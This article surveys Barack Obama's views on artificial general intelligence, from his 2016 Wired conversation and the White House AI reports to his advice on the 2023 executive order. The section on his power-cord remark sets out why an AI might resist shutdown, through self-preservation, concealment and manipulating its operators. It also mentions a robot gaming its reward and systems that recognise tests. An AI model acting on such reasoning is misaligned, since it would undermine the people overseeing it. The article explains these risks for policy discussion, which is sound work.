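# Barack Obama on artificial general intelligence and AI risk

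## General AI and Obama's 2016 conversation in Wired

Barack Obama, in office from 2009 to 2017, was the first US president to discuss general AI and superintelligence at length in public. He did so in a conversation that Wired published on 12 October 2016, in the last months of his second term. He treated a machine takeover as a remote possibility and told his security staff to worry about hostile people first. By September 2026 he was writing of "potential catastrophe" and asking for laws.

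Specialized AI, also called narrow AI, is built for one kind of task, such as driving a car, recognising images or playing the board game Go. All AI in 2016 was specialized. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

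### How the worry reached the White House

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, combined these ideas into one argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI able to improve its own design might move quickly from human level to far beyond it. It would then pursue whatever objective its makers had given it, and if they had specified that objective badly, they might be unable to correct it.

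Famous people had taken up the warning by 2015. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, most people had associated the subject with "random Internet crackpots" until Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke up. Doubters then fell back on the claim that no real expert in the field shared the concern. Not all of these warnings were independent. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said he agreed with Hawking and Musk when he called the future "scary and very bad for people," in a passage that *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) reproduces.

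Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In April 2023, more than six years after Obama left office, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation, not to promote his companies. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, but Musk did not say whether that was the meeting he meant.

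### Specialized AI and general AI

Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of Wired and chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him, according to MIT News' *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence*. Scott Dadich, Wired's editor-in-chief, moderated. The three met in August in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, as Futurism's *Obama* reports, and the conversation was published on the same day as a White House report on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, listed the conversation and the report together as "a major development" in *MIRI's November 2016 Newsletter* (2016), which the Future of Life Institute reposted.

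Dadich began by asking Obama when he knew that the age of AI had arrived. Obama replied that AI had been "seeping into our lives" without people noticing, partly because popular culture shapes how they think about it. He said films show generalized AI, in which computers become smarter than people, decide that people are not much use, and drug them or plug them into the Matrix, whereas people already had specialized AI in medicine, transport and electricity distribution. He gathered from his science advisers that general AI remained "a reasonably long way away". The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* and Crosbie's *Obama Reassures USA* both highlighted that phrase. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the White House body behind that day's report, estimated that general AI was at least decades away.

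He still thought general AI worth some attention. It "stretches our imaginations", he said, and it raises questions about choice and free will that also apply to specialized AI. Obama valued the subject as an exercise that could inform decisions about existing systems, whereas Bostrom wanted people to work on general AI because it might one day exist. Obama's description of general AI also assumes more than the term requires, since a general AI need only match people. Bostrom's argument requires only that computers pursue a badly specified objective very well, not that they form a low opinion of humanity.

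Ito said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He himself thought it would take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", and he suggested that one could monitor when those were likely to come. *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships* (Madanapalle, 2016) wrongly gave the ten-year figure as Ito's own belief. His suggestion was more useful than a date because observers can check progress against a list of missing breakthroughs, though it assumes that people can tell in advance which breakthroughs are missing.

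### The power cord

Obama joked to Ito that you just needed somebody close to the power cord to yank the electricity out of the wall when you saw general AI about to happen. It would be unfair to read this as policy, but many people seriously suggest the same thing, and the standard reply is a central part of the case for worrying about general AI.

The reply starts from the observation that a system is less likely to achieve almost any goal if someone switches it off. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of completing its task if it keeps running and no chance if someone unplugs it, and it estimates a 20 percent chance of being unplugged. If it does nothing to prevent this, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. If it first secures its power supply, its chance rises towards 90 percent. A system that selects plans by their chance of success will therefore secure the supply,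 unless doing so lowers that chance by more than the 18 points it recovers or its designers have given it some reason to accept shutdown. The calculation involves no fear of death or hostility to people, and it applies equally to a system whose task is to cure a disease.

To resist being shut down, a system must be able to represent its own shutdown, plan around it and act on the plan. No AI in 2016 was close to doing this. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year, chose moves on a board, and none of those moves could protect its power supply. Pulling the power cord was therefore a good answer for the AI systems of the time. But Obama's joke was about general AI, which by definition matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks and so could work out what a power cord does.

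*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, gives several answers to the question "Why can't we just unplug it?" The AI might spread like a computer virus, so that no single machine holds it. It might be so deeply built into power grids, communications and finance that shutting it down would wreck the things people depend on. Or it might conceal what it was until it was too late to intervene. Concealment is the most serious problem for Obama's version, which relies on the person by the wall seeing the danger approach.

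The person assigned to pull the plug is a weak point too. Hogg (2023) reports in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, predicted in 2023 that AI would learn to manipulate people into leaving it on. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that if a system gains power fast enough, nobody can react in time, even with a hand on the plug. It also asks who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug something. A company earning money from a system and a government afraid of it may interpret the same warning signs differently.

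These arguments concern systems that did not exist in 2016, and they do not prove that a general AI would resist shutdown. Its makers might find a way to build one that accepts it. The joke assumes they will succeed, but that would be an achievement in alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Regulators have since adopted the sensible part of the idea. The European Union's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure on high-risk systems, and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, call for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that misbehaves. Such mechanisms help with a faulty system that does nothing to avoid them. For the harder case of a system that does, *Un-unpluggability* recommends not building systems that people cannot unplug, and that work has to happen well before there are signs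 of trouble.

### Hostile people before rogue machines

When Dadich raised the fear that AI might outpace human understanding, Obama turned to a problem in specialized AI that he considered more immediate. He reasoned that if a computer could play Go, an algorithm for maximizing profits on the stock exchange was within sight, and whoever got there first might bring down the market. His other example was an algorithm whose only job was to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles. If it taught itself and was very effective, he said, "then you've got problems". Uproxx published this passage alongside the instruction he said he had given his national security team: "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about the ability of hostile actors, including non-state ones, to penetrate systems. He saw this as an extension of existing cybersecurity work,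 against attackers who would now be better equipped.

Obama's nuclear example is less purely a case of misuse than he made it. Somebody hostile sets the goal, but the danger also comes from a self-teaching program that pursues one objective with great skill and disregards everything else, which is the part Bostrom worried about. If the same program had a harmless-sounding objective, a far wider range of abilities and a well-meaning owner, the example would be one of loss of control.

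*President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (Schneier, 2016) reprints the passage in which Obama used medicine as a model for defence. Obama said that people think of security as armour and walls, but that walls can't keep out an airborne flu, and that he spent a lot of time worrying about pandemics. He said a country needs public health systems all over the world, triggers that show when something is emerging, and protocols for making vaccines quickly. He thought the same model could help with cybersecurity and "the AI threats". That phrase sounded odd enough in 2016 that one reader of Schneier's blog suspected "AI" was a transcription error for "AV", meaning antivirus. Another reader pointed out that security measures can harm a society, just as an overactive immune system attacks the body it protects.

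The public health comparison is a good model for misuse. There are many attackers and many vulnerable systems, some attacks will get through, and how fast the defenders notice and recover matters most. The comparison suits loss of control less well, because public health systems learn from their first cases, which would be impossible after the worst outcome Bostrom describes.

Did Obama's ranking follow from the distance of general AI? Three weeks after the interview the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the case against that kind of inference, though their target was somebody else. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive, found that 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", and called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial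 Intelligence*, replied that by this logic people should also ignore climate change. Bostrom had written explicitly that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. They added that in his own survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. (That figure lumps the merely bad together with the catastrophic, so it says less about extinction than it might seem to.)

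How far away general AI is matters only relative to how long it takes to make it safe. If it is 40 years away, ten years of safety work can wait, but 50 years of work should already have begun. Obama gave an impression of how far away general AI was but did not say how long making it safe would take. Dafoe and Russell noted that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that nobody had solved it since, which suggests that the work will not be quick, although few people had been trying. The arrival date was also uncertain. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This anecdote shows the risk of relying on experts' predictions, though it cannot show that experts are usually wrong about such things.

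So distance alone does not support the ranking. The instruction is easier to defend with some further premises. Obama was addressing people whose job was to stop attacks, and attackers could already use specialized AI, while controlling general AI was a research problem on which a national security team could do little. He also said "as much" and "yet", so he was setting an order of priority, which falls well short of Etzioni's dismissal. But he did not say who else in government should take up the slower problem. His remarks on pandemics weigh against the instruction, since that model is meant to build warning systems before an outbreak.

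### Regulation, research money and work

Obama wanted government to begin with "a relatively light touch" on regulation, investing heavily in research and keeping basic and applied researchers in conversation. As technologies matured and had to fit into existing rules, government would need to be "involved a little bit more". He did not want to force every new technology into an old category, but he wanted the rules to reflect a broad set of values, because otherwise the technology might disadvantage certain groups.

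This sequence makes sense for driverless cars, because regulators can adjust the rules as accidents accumulate. For general AI, it depends on the same assumption as the power cord remark, that people will recognize when to intervene and still have enough time to do it. Musk, by his own account, had asked for regulation sooner.

Obama wanted public funding to do more than speed up AI research. In a passage that ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* excerpts, he said government funding had to be part of the effort if the country wanted "the values of a diverse community" in these technologies. He had been reminded that the space program cost half a percent of GDP, which he put at $80 billion a year in current dollars, while the government was spending "probably less than a billion" on AI. He also complained that society's commitment to basic research had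 weakened along with its confidence in collective action. Ito observed that most of the billion-dollar labs now belonged to business. Ito also worried that the people doing the work were a "predominately male gang of kids, mostly white" who were more at ease with computers than with people and hoped that general AI would spare them the mess of politics.

Obama gave the example of a self-driving car that can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger. "It's a moral decision, and who's setting up those rules?" he asked. His question is about whose values should count, and public funding plausibly affects the answer because it influences who does the research and what they study. Alignment is a separate problem, since even a perfectly representative committee could agree on the rules for a general AI and still not know how to make the system follow them. The conversation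 covered the choice of values at some length but hardly touched on how to get a machine to adopt them.

Obama said most people were asking whether a machine would take their job, not thinking about the singularity, the imagined point at which machines improve themselves faster than humans can follow. Earlier in 2016 he had warned that many Americans earning $20 an hour or less could lose their work to AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial 'white male' intelligence* (2016). In Wired he called himself an optimist, because earlier technologies had created new jobs and raised living standards, but he thought this period might be "slightly different" because AI could apply so widely. He expected highly skilled people to use it to extend their reach, while people with low skills and low wages would become "more and more redundant" and those who kept their jobs might have their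 pay held down. He called for a "societal conversation" about managing the transition and left open whether a universal income was the answer, a debate he expected to last ten or twenty years.

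## The White House reports on AI of 2016

The White House published three reports on AI in the last months of Obama's presidency. Two, both by the National Science and Technology Council, came out in October 2016, on the day of the Wired conversation. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed the field and made 23 recommendations, and *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set out what research the government should fund. The third, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, followed on 20 December and dealt with jobs.

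The work began in May, when the White House science office announced a new NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies sent members, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. The science office held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for comments. Staff drafted the policy report between May and September, according to slides from the HPC User Forum. A separate task force wrote the research plan, and economists and policy staff in the Executive Office wrote the December report.

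The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers at the early workshops wanted to put near-term problems ahead of general AI. Oren Etzioni opened the series by arguing that there was ample time to deal with general AI later and that current effort should go to issues such as jobs and privacy. In written comments to the White House, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said experts largely agreed that AI would eventually surpass people in general reasoning but disagreed widely about when. The NSTC's eventual position was closer to Etzioni's.

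### The forecast for general AI

The NSTC called general AI a "notional future AI system" and saw a "broad chasm" between it and the specialized AI of the day. Decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding specialized systems had made little headway, because each problem seemed to need its own methods. The NSTC agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

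Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote in their covering letter to the October 2016 report that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. In the letter that opens the December report, they and three colleagues wrote "unlikely" instead. They did not explain the change, which may have been only an edit.

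The forecast had weaker support than its wording suggests. In the research plan published alongside it, the task force wrote that there was "no general consensus", although most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away. The NSTC said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level general AI by 2040. Someone who gives even odds by 2040, and assumes the same chance each year until it happens, must put the chance by 2036 at about 44 percent. A researcher who expected the breakthrough late in the period would give a lower figure, but probably not one as low as "very unlikely".

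The NSTC called such predictions highly uncertain, and it had good evidence. One review of 50 years of technology forecasts had found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another review, of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, had found that most of them put general AI less than 20 years away. The NSTC concluded that people are too optimistic about AI. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. This record is a fair reason to doubt claims that general AI is close, but if long-range forecasts are little better than coin flips, confident claims that it is far away deserve the same doubt.

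### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a conjectured process in which an AI improves its own design, and each version builds a better one faster. The NSTC wrote that "some predict" such a process, with machines quickly leaving humans far behind. In the worst version, it said, people would at best lose control of their destiny and at worst become extinct. It reported that many researchers held a "more positive view", in which AI systems are helpers and teammates that people design to operate safely and ethically. People who worry about an intelligence explosion also want safe helpers, so these are not really competing forecasts, and the dispute is over how hard such helpers will be to get.

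In a footnote, the NSTC doubted that explosive growth in machine intelligence was likely or even possible, and thought it just as plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually after passing the human level. The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If the first doubling of an AI's ability takes two years and every later doubling takes half as long as the last, the times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to only four years, and ability grows until it reaches a physical limit. If every doubling takes two years, ability grows 32-fold in a decade, which is fast but leaves people time to react. If each doubling is harder than the last, progress slows. In 2016 nobody had the data to tell which case was right, since no AI was doing a significant share of AI research.

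### Why the NSTC wanted little effect on policy

The NSTC judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety risks, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It accepted that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, but said such concerns should not be the main driver of policy.

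If the same policy is best either way, a government doesn't need to settle who is right about superintelligence. This argument depends on how far the policies coincide, and in some areas they do. The NSTC quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which uses a cleaning robot as its example. If its owners reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. This is a small-scale example of the badly specified objective that worried Bostrom, and learning to prevent it in a cleaning robot may help researchers with more capable systems. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) highlighted this discussion, along with the NSTC's use of one of MIRI's papers on failed AI predictions.

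The overlap is weaker where a failure cannot be corrected. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, advised one workshop to make a long list of possible bad outcomes and test for each. The NSTC applied this to a photo-captioning program that had labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, an error that more testing on faces could have caught. Such testing works for failures that somebody has thought of, and it assumes that the system will behave the same way outside the test, which might not be true of a system capable enough to recognize a test.

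If the fears are justified, a government should also want safety research to run well ahead of research on general AI, and it might hesitate to fund general AI research at all. Otherwise, it has no reason to wait. The research plan made general-purpose AI a subject for long-term federal funding. The policy report quoted Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, saying that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]".

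Some critics thought the administration was complacent. HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* quoted the "same policies" sentence and accused the NSTC of betting that the warnings from Elon Musk and others were not worth worrying about today. The NSTC had argued that the government did not have to bet, but the criticism has force wherever the right policies depend on whether the warnings are justified. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to officials comparing the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, and said a better comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He conceded that they had only reported what "many" people said. He suspected, though this is hard to check, that they knew it was an underestimate and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

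Given what people knew in 2016, the NSTC was right about regulation. A law on superintelligence would have had no system to apply to, and officials would have had to guess what one would look like. The NSTC's position on research was weaker, since safety work may have to start long before general AI is close, and a modest programme would have cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. The NSTC did ask for research on long-term risks, so the practical question is how much of that research the government planned to support.

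### Safety research and the federal budget

The fourth of the research plan's seven strategies is to "ensure the safety and security of AI systems". The task force gave four reasons why this is difficult. AI systems work in environments too complex to test exhaustively. Systems that learn after deployment may be hard to predict. People have trouble translating their goals into computer instructions, so a system's goals may differ from the ones its programmers intended. And performance often depends on how human users respond. The third reason is again Bostrom's problem, which the plan treats as an ordinary engineering difficulty.

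Most of the work the task force proposed under this strategy concerns existing systems. It wanted AI that could explain its results to a doctor, for instance, and better defences against attackers who tamper with training data. It also wanted better verification, which checks that a system meets its formal specification, and better validation, which checks that it meets the user's needs. A system can pass verification but fail validation if its specification is wrong.

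The part on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" is two sentences long. The task force wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that the software would make substantial changes to itself. It called for research on four kinds of protection:

- self-monitoring, so that a system checks whether its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
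- confinement, to keep a system from getting out while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that provably survive when a system modifies itself

The last item on the list addresses a problem that ordinary software testing does not, which is that a program able to rewrite itself might also rewrite the part that makes it safe. Confinement and provably stable values would have had little use in 2016, and they make most sense as preparation for the systems that the NSTC thought should hardly affect current policy.

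The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, and its preliminary estimate for 2016 was $1.2 billion. That was somewhat more than Obama had guessed in Wired. The NSTC said there was a strong case for spending more, citing a Council of Economic Advisers analysis that found that doubling or tripling research spending across all fields would benefit the country. It recommended a "steady increase" in AI research without naming a sum. The government wanted AI to be both more capable and safer, but it did not explain in the reports how it would divide the money between these goals, and the spending totals do not separate safety research from the rest.

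### Milestones, and the forecast in 2026

Joi Ito had suggested to Obama that one could watch for the breakthroughs that general AI still needed. At its workshops, the NSTC had asked researchers how the government would recognize that general AI was approaching. Some expected systems to handle gradually broader and less structured tasks, and suggested as a milestone a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others looked for a single method that could do what had previously taken several. A third group pointed to specific technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to another. A program that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

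The NSTC made three recommendations on this basis. Its AI subcommittee should monitor developments, keep the list of milestones up to date and report regularly to senior officials, and to the public when appropriate. The government should watch for milestones in other countries. Companies should tell the government about their general progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon. The NSTC warned that competition might make commercial labs more secretive and monitoring harder. The three recommendations were its most useful proposals on general AI, because they did not depend on its forecast being right. But it did not say what senior officials should do once they learned that a milestone had been reached.

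Ten years later, two of the three milestones have been reached. One method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, now produces systems that translate, write software, analyse images and prove theorems. Any chatbot can make the transfer from English and Spanish to Russian poetry. Household robots have lagged behind, though housecleaning tests a machine's dexterity as much as its intelligence. The NSTC had thought it infeasible to generalize a specialized system into one that could do everything. Language models began with the narrow task of predicting the next word, and by expanding that approach researchers have crossed much of the chasm the NSTC described.

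Holdren and Smith's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, and whether it has failed so far depends on how strictly one reads the NSTC's phrase "the full range of cognitive tasks". The best models of late 2026 solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they also make mistakes that a careful person would not. A strict reader can therefore say that general AI has not arrived. It is much harder to still call it "very unlikely" by 2036, especially now that AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, which is the first step of the loop that the NSTC described. Nobody could reasonably have expected officials in 2016 to foresee language models of this kind, but they could have given a wider range of dates, which their own sources supported.

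### Jobs exposed to automation

The December report grew out of the NSTC's recommendation that the White House study AI's effects on jobs by the end of the year. In a web post announcing the report under the same title, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), White House officials said that drivers and cashiers were likely to be among those affected, but that the evidence did not allow specific predictions.

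The Executive Office of the President reported estimates that between 9 and 47 percent of jobs were at risk over the next decade or two. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford produced the higher figure by asking AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace, then counting the people employed in them. Researchers at the OECD produced the lower figure by looking at the individual tasks within each job. Most occupations mix tasks that a machine could do with tasks that it could not, so the OECD researchers estimated that many jobs would change but few would disappear.

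The administration's economists estimated what share of jobs self-driving vehicles threatened in each of six groups of drivers, taking into account the drivers' other tasks. A school bus driver also looks after children, for example, while a long-distance truck driver mostly drives.

| Drivers | Jobs in 2015 | Share threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 1,678,280 | 80–100% |
| Light trucks and deliveries | 826,510 | 20–60% |
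| School and special-client buses | 505,560 | 30–40% |
| Self-employed, such as Uber drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% |
| Taxis and chauffeured cars | 180,960 | 60–100% |
| City and intercity buses | 168,620 | 60–100% |

An estimate based on whole occupations would classify all 3.7 million jobs as at risk. The administration considered the other tasks in those jobs and estimated 2.2 to 3.1 million. None of these figures is a forecast of unemployment, because they leave out new jobs and a technology can take decades to spread after it first works. For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more.

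The economists expected the burden to fall on poorly paid workers. Using Frey and Osborne's data, they wrote that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying over $40. However, the accompanying chart labels these numbers as median probabilities of automation, and a median probability of 83 percent does not mean that 83 percent of low-paid jobs are at high risk. The OECD researchers likewise found that 44 percent of workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with only 1 percent of those with a degree. This part of the analysis has aged badly, because the AI of 2026 is strongest at writing, programming and analysis, which are largely graduates' work.

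The administration proposed a long list of policies, many of which Obama had already put to Congress:

- more AI research, including on cyberdefence and fraud detection, a more diverse AI workforce and support for competition
- wider access to preschool, computer science in every school and two free years of community college
- six times as much money for job training, which at $6,000 a person would retrain another 2.5 million people a year, and more apprenticeships
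- 26 weeks of unemployment benefits in every state, with up to 52 more where unemployment was high
- wage insurance, to replace up to half the lost pay of displaced workers who took a worse-paid job
- stronger food and cash assistance, and $2 billion to test emergency aid for families in crisis
- a higher minimum wage, wider overtime pay and stronger unions
- fewer housing and licensing barriers for workers who want to move, and help for struggling areas
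- higher taxes on capital, including a top rate of 28 percent on capital gains and dividends

Obama had left the question of a universal income open in Wired, but the report includes Furman's case against replacing the safety net with one. Furman argued that automation would not make most people unemployable, but that workers might lack the skills for the new jobs or fail to find them. He thought training and job-search help addressed that problem more directly than a cash grant, which he saw as giving up on keeping people in work. His argument depends on there being enough new jobs. Elsewhere in the report, officials considered what they called the speculative possibility that AI would replace much of human labour, in which case society might need some way other than wages to share out what it produces.

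Officials also wrote that most of these policies would be important regardless of AI. The NSTC made the same argument about superintelligence, but it is stronger here because retraining and wage insurance help people who lose their jobs for any reason. Officials added that job losses far beyond past experience would call for a more aggressive response. The October report contains no comparable plan for the early arrival of general AI.

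### What later governments kept

The December report fulfilled one recommendation, but Obama left office a month later. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) had observed in October that the administration left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and did not push for broad regulation of AI. A court had blocked the new overtime rule before the December report came out.

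Of the 2016 reports, the research plan lasted longest. AAAI (2018), the main association of AI researchers, called it "a significant document" when the Trump administration asked for comments on it. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) updated it after President Trump ordered a national AI initiative in February 2019. Under President Biden, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reused text from 2016, described the 2019 strategies as broadly valid and added a new one.

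The 2016 task force had also asked for better coordination of AI research across the government, because NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, had no working group on AI. By 2023 NITRD had one, which reported how much agencies spent on AI. The NSTC subcommittee that was supposed to track milestones also still existed, but that is not evidence that it ever told senior officials how close general AI was.

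## Obama on AI after the presidency, 2017 to 2025

For most of the nine years after the White House reports, Obama spoke about AI as a threat to jobs and to shared facts. In autumn 2023 he also raised the misuse of powerful models and, briefly, the possibility that models would not do what their makers intended.

### Automation and disinformation, 2017 to 2022

In his *Farewell Address* (2017), given in Chicago ten days before his term ended, Obama said the next wave of economic disruption would come from the "relentless pace of automation" and not from overseas. He said automation would make many good middle-class jobs obsolete, and he called for a "new social compact". The day before he left office, he said on the podcast Pod Save America that automation was already the main reason jobs were disappearing. He expected it to displace people in office buildings as well as drivers, according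 to FreightWaves' *Automation is relentless*. A month earlier, his economists had predicted that it would mainly hurt low-paid workers.

Obama returned to AI in the Nelson Mandela Annual Lecture in Johannesburg on 17 July 2018. He said that technology had overtaken outsourcing as the biggest challenge to workers in countries like his, and that AI "is here and it is accelerating". According to CBS News' transcript, *Former President Obama's full speech in South Africa* (2018), he argued that a job provides dignity, structure and a sense of purpose as well as money. He wanted governments to consider a universal income, a review of the working week and new ways of retraining the young. He did not choose between a universal income and a shorter week, but his argument gives some reason to prefer a shorter week, because it would share out the remaining work, whereas a universal income would replace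 only the lost pay.

That year he also put *Life 3.0*, by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, on his year-end list of favourite books, according to The CEO Library's *Books on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Tegmark writes at length about superintelligence and how people might lose control of it. Obama had evidently come across the argument again, though listing the book doesn't show whether he accepted it.

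By 2022 Obama was more worried about disinformation. In a speech at Stanford University on 21 April, mostly about social media, he warned that AI would make it more sophisticated. He had watched deepfakes (fabricated recordings that imitate a real person) in which he appeared to say things he had never said. He thought that without standards, the consequences for elections, courts and the rules of evidence would be "frightening and profound".

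In the Stanford speech, Obama also made an early version of the request he would later make of AI companies. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2022), he said that a meat packer can keep its technique for preserving hot dogs secret but has to tell the meat inspector. He argued that social media companies should likewise open their products to researchers and regulators, because outsiders could not predict what the algorithms would do and "sometimes, even the people who build them aren't sure". Yet he ended by saying that "tools don't control us. We control them". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since people do not fully control a tool whose behaviour its builders cannot predict.

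### Obama's part in Biden's executive order

Obama advised President Biden for months on the AI executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The fullest account is the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House’s AI approach* (2023), which both men's offices confirmed. Obama noticed the AI breakthroughs of 2022 and discussed them with Biden, who urged him to consult the administration. The two talked about an order by phone in June 2023 and again over lunch. At Biden's request, Obama then joined conversations with Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Zients's deputy Bruce Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

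He also tried to influence people outside the White House. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports, citing an aide, that he met AI executives and pressed them on bias, discrimination and national security. He talked to researchers and advocacy groups, and discussed with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, how Congress should approach AI. The Washington Examiner, which spoke to a senior official in his office about his outreach, reported that he played a key role in the agreement that encouraged companies to test new models before release. Fifteen companies made such voluntary safety commitments, which are not legally enforceable.

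Obama was clearly an influential adviser on the order, but the evidence that he drafted any of it is thin. The aides who told Landers and Barr that he "helped draft" it described advice, meetings and persuasion, and neither account attributes a particular provision to him. Zients said on the record that Obama's advice had been "critical". Both offices had an interest in a flattering story, though they are unlikely to have invented the meetings.

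In his own statement on the order, which Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden’s Executive Order* reproduces, Obama set out for the first time since 2016 what he thought the worst dangers were. He said it made sense that governments and companies were concentrating on "extreme risks and national security threats", such as the possibility that anyone with an internet connection might create a new strain of smallpox, get access to nuclear codes or attack critical infrastructure. These are all examples of misuse, and he had already mentioned nuclear codes in his Wired conversation. He was glad that the administration was also thinking about harms that might be far more common, such as discrimination and the erosion of shared facts.

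Obama welcomed the requirement that developers of the most powerful models share key information with the government, and asked Congress to fund the work. He also named the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, among the groups already tackling "these questions". He didn't explain the choice, but it suggests that his concerns may have extended beyond criminals and discrimination.

### The Decoder interview

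Hours after Biden signed the order, Obama spoke with Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, for the podcast Decoder. The interview came out on 7 November 2023 and contains his most detailed remarks on AI between the Wired conversation and 2026.

Obama had changed his mind about how fast AI would develop. He recalled that his advisers in 2016 found AI enormously promising but suspected they were exaggerating how soon it would arrive. In the previous year or two, he said, even the people building large language models had started to realize that the technology was moving faster, and might be more powerful, than they had imagined. He had asked for a comparison from one executive, whom he described as "a pretty sober guy" who had lived through several booms and busts, and the executive and his team settled on electricity. Obama said that the more he looked into it, the more he thought AI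 would be as disruptive as its proponents expected.

These reasons depend heavily on claims by people who were selling AI, and Obama acknowledged that the industry had "no shortage of hyperbole". The developers' surprise is better evidence than their enthusiasm, because by expressing it they admitted that their earlier forecasts had been too low. The comparison with electricity is less helpful. It conveys how widely AI might spread through an economy, but Bostrom had worried about AI pursuing objectives, which electricity does not do.

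Obama began with much the same dangers as in his statement: somebody in a basement developing a smallpox variant, and non-state actors hacking infrastructure. He added the effect of AI on children. He also went beyond his 2016 position. When Patel said that people would tell computers to do things and the computers would do them, Obama interjected, "We hope they do what we think we're telling them to do." He later named "the alignment problem", said that even developers were not entirely confident about what their models were doing, and spoke of preventing "rogue programs" from hacking into the financial system.

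In Wired, Obama described a dangerous algorithm with a hostile person behind it. By 2023 he was describing a rogue program, which needs no such person, so he accepted the general idea that an AI might do serious damage against its makers' wishes. He thought of that damage as a breach of the financial system, which is serious but recoverable.

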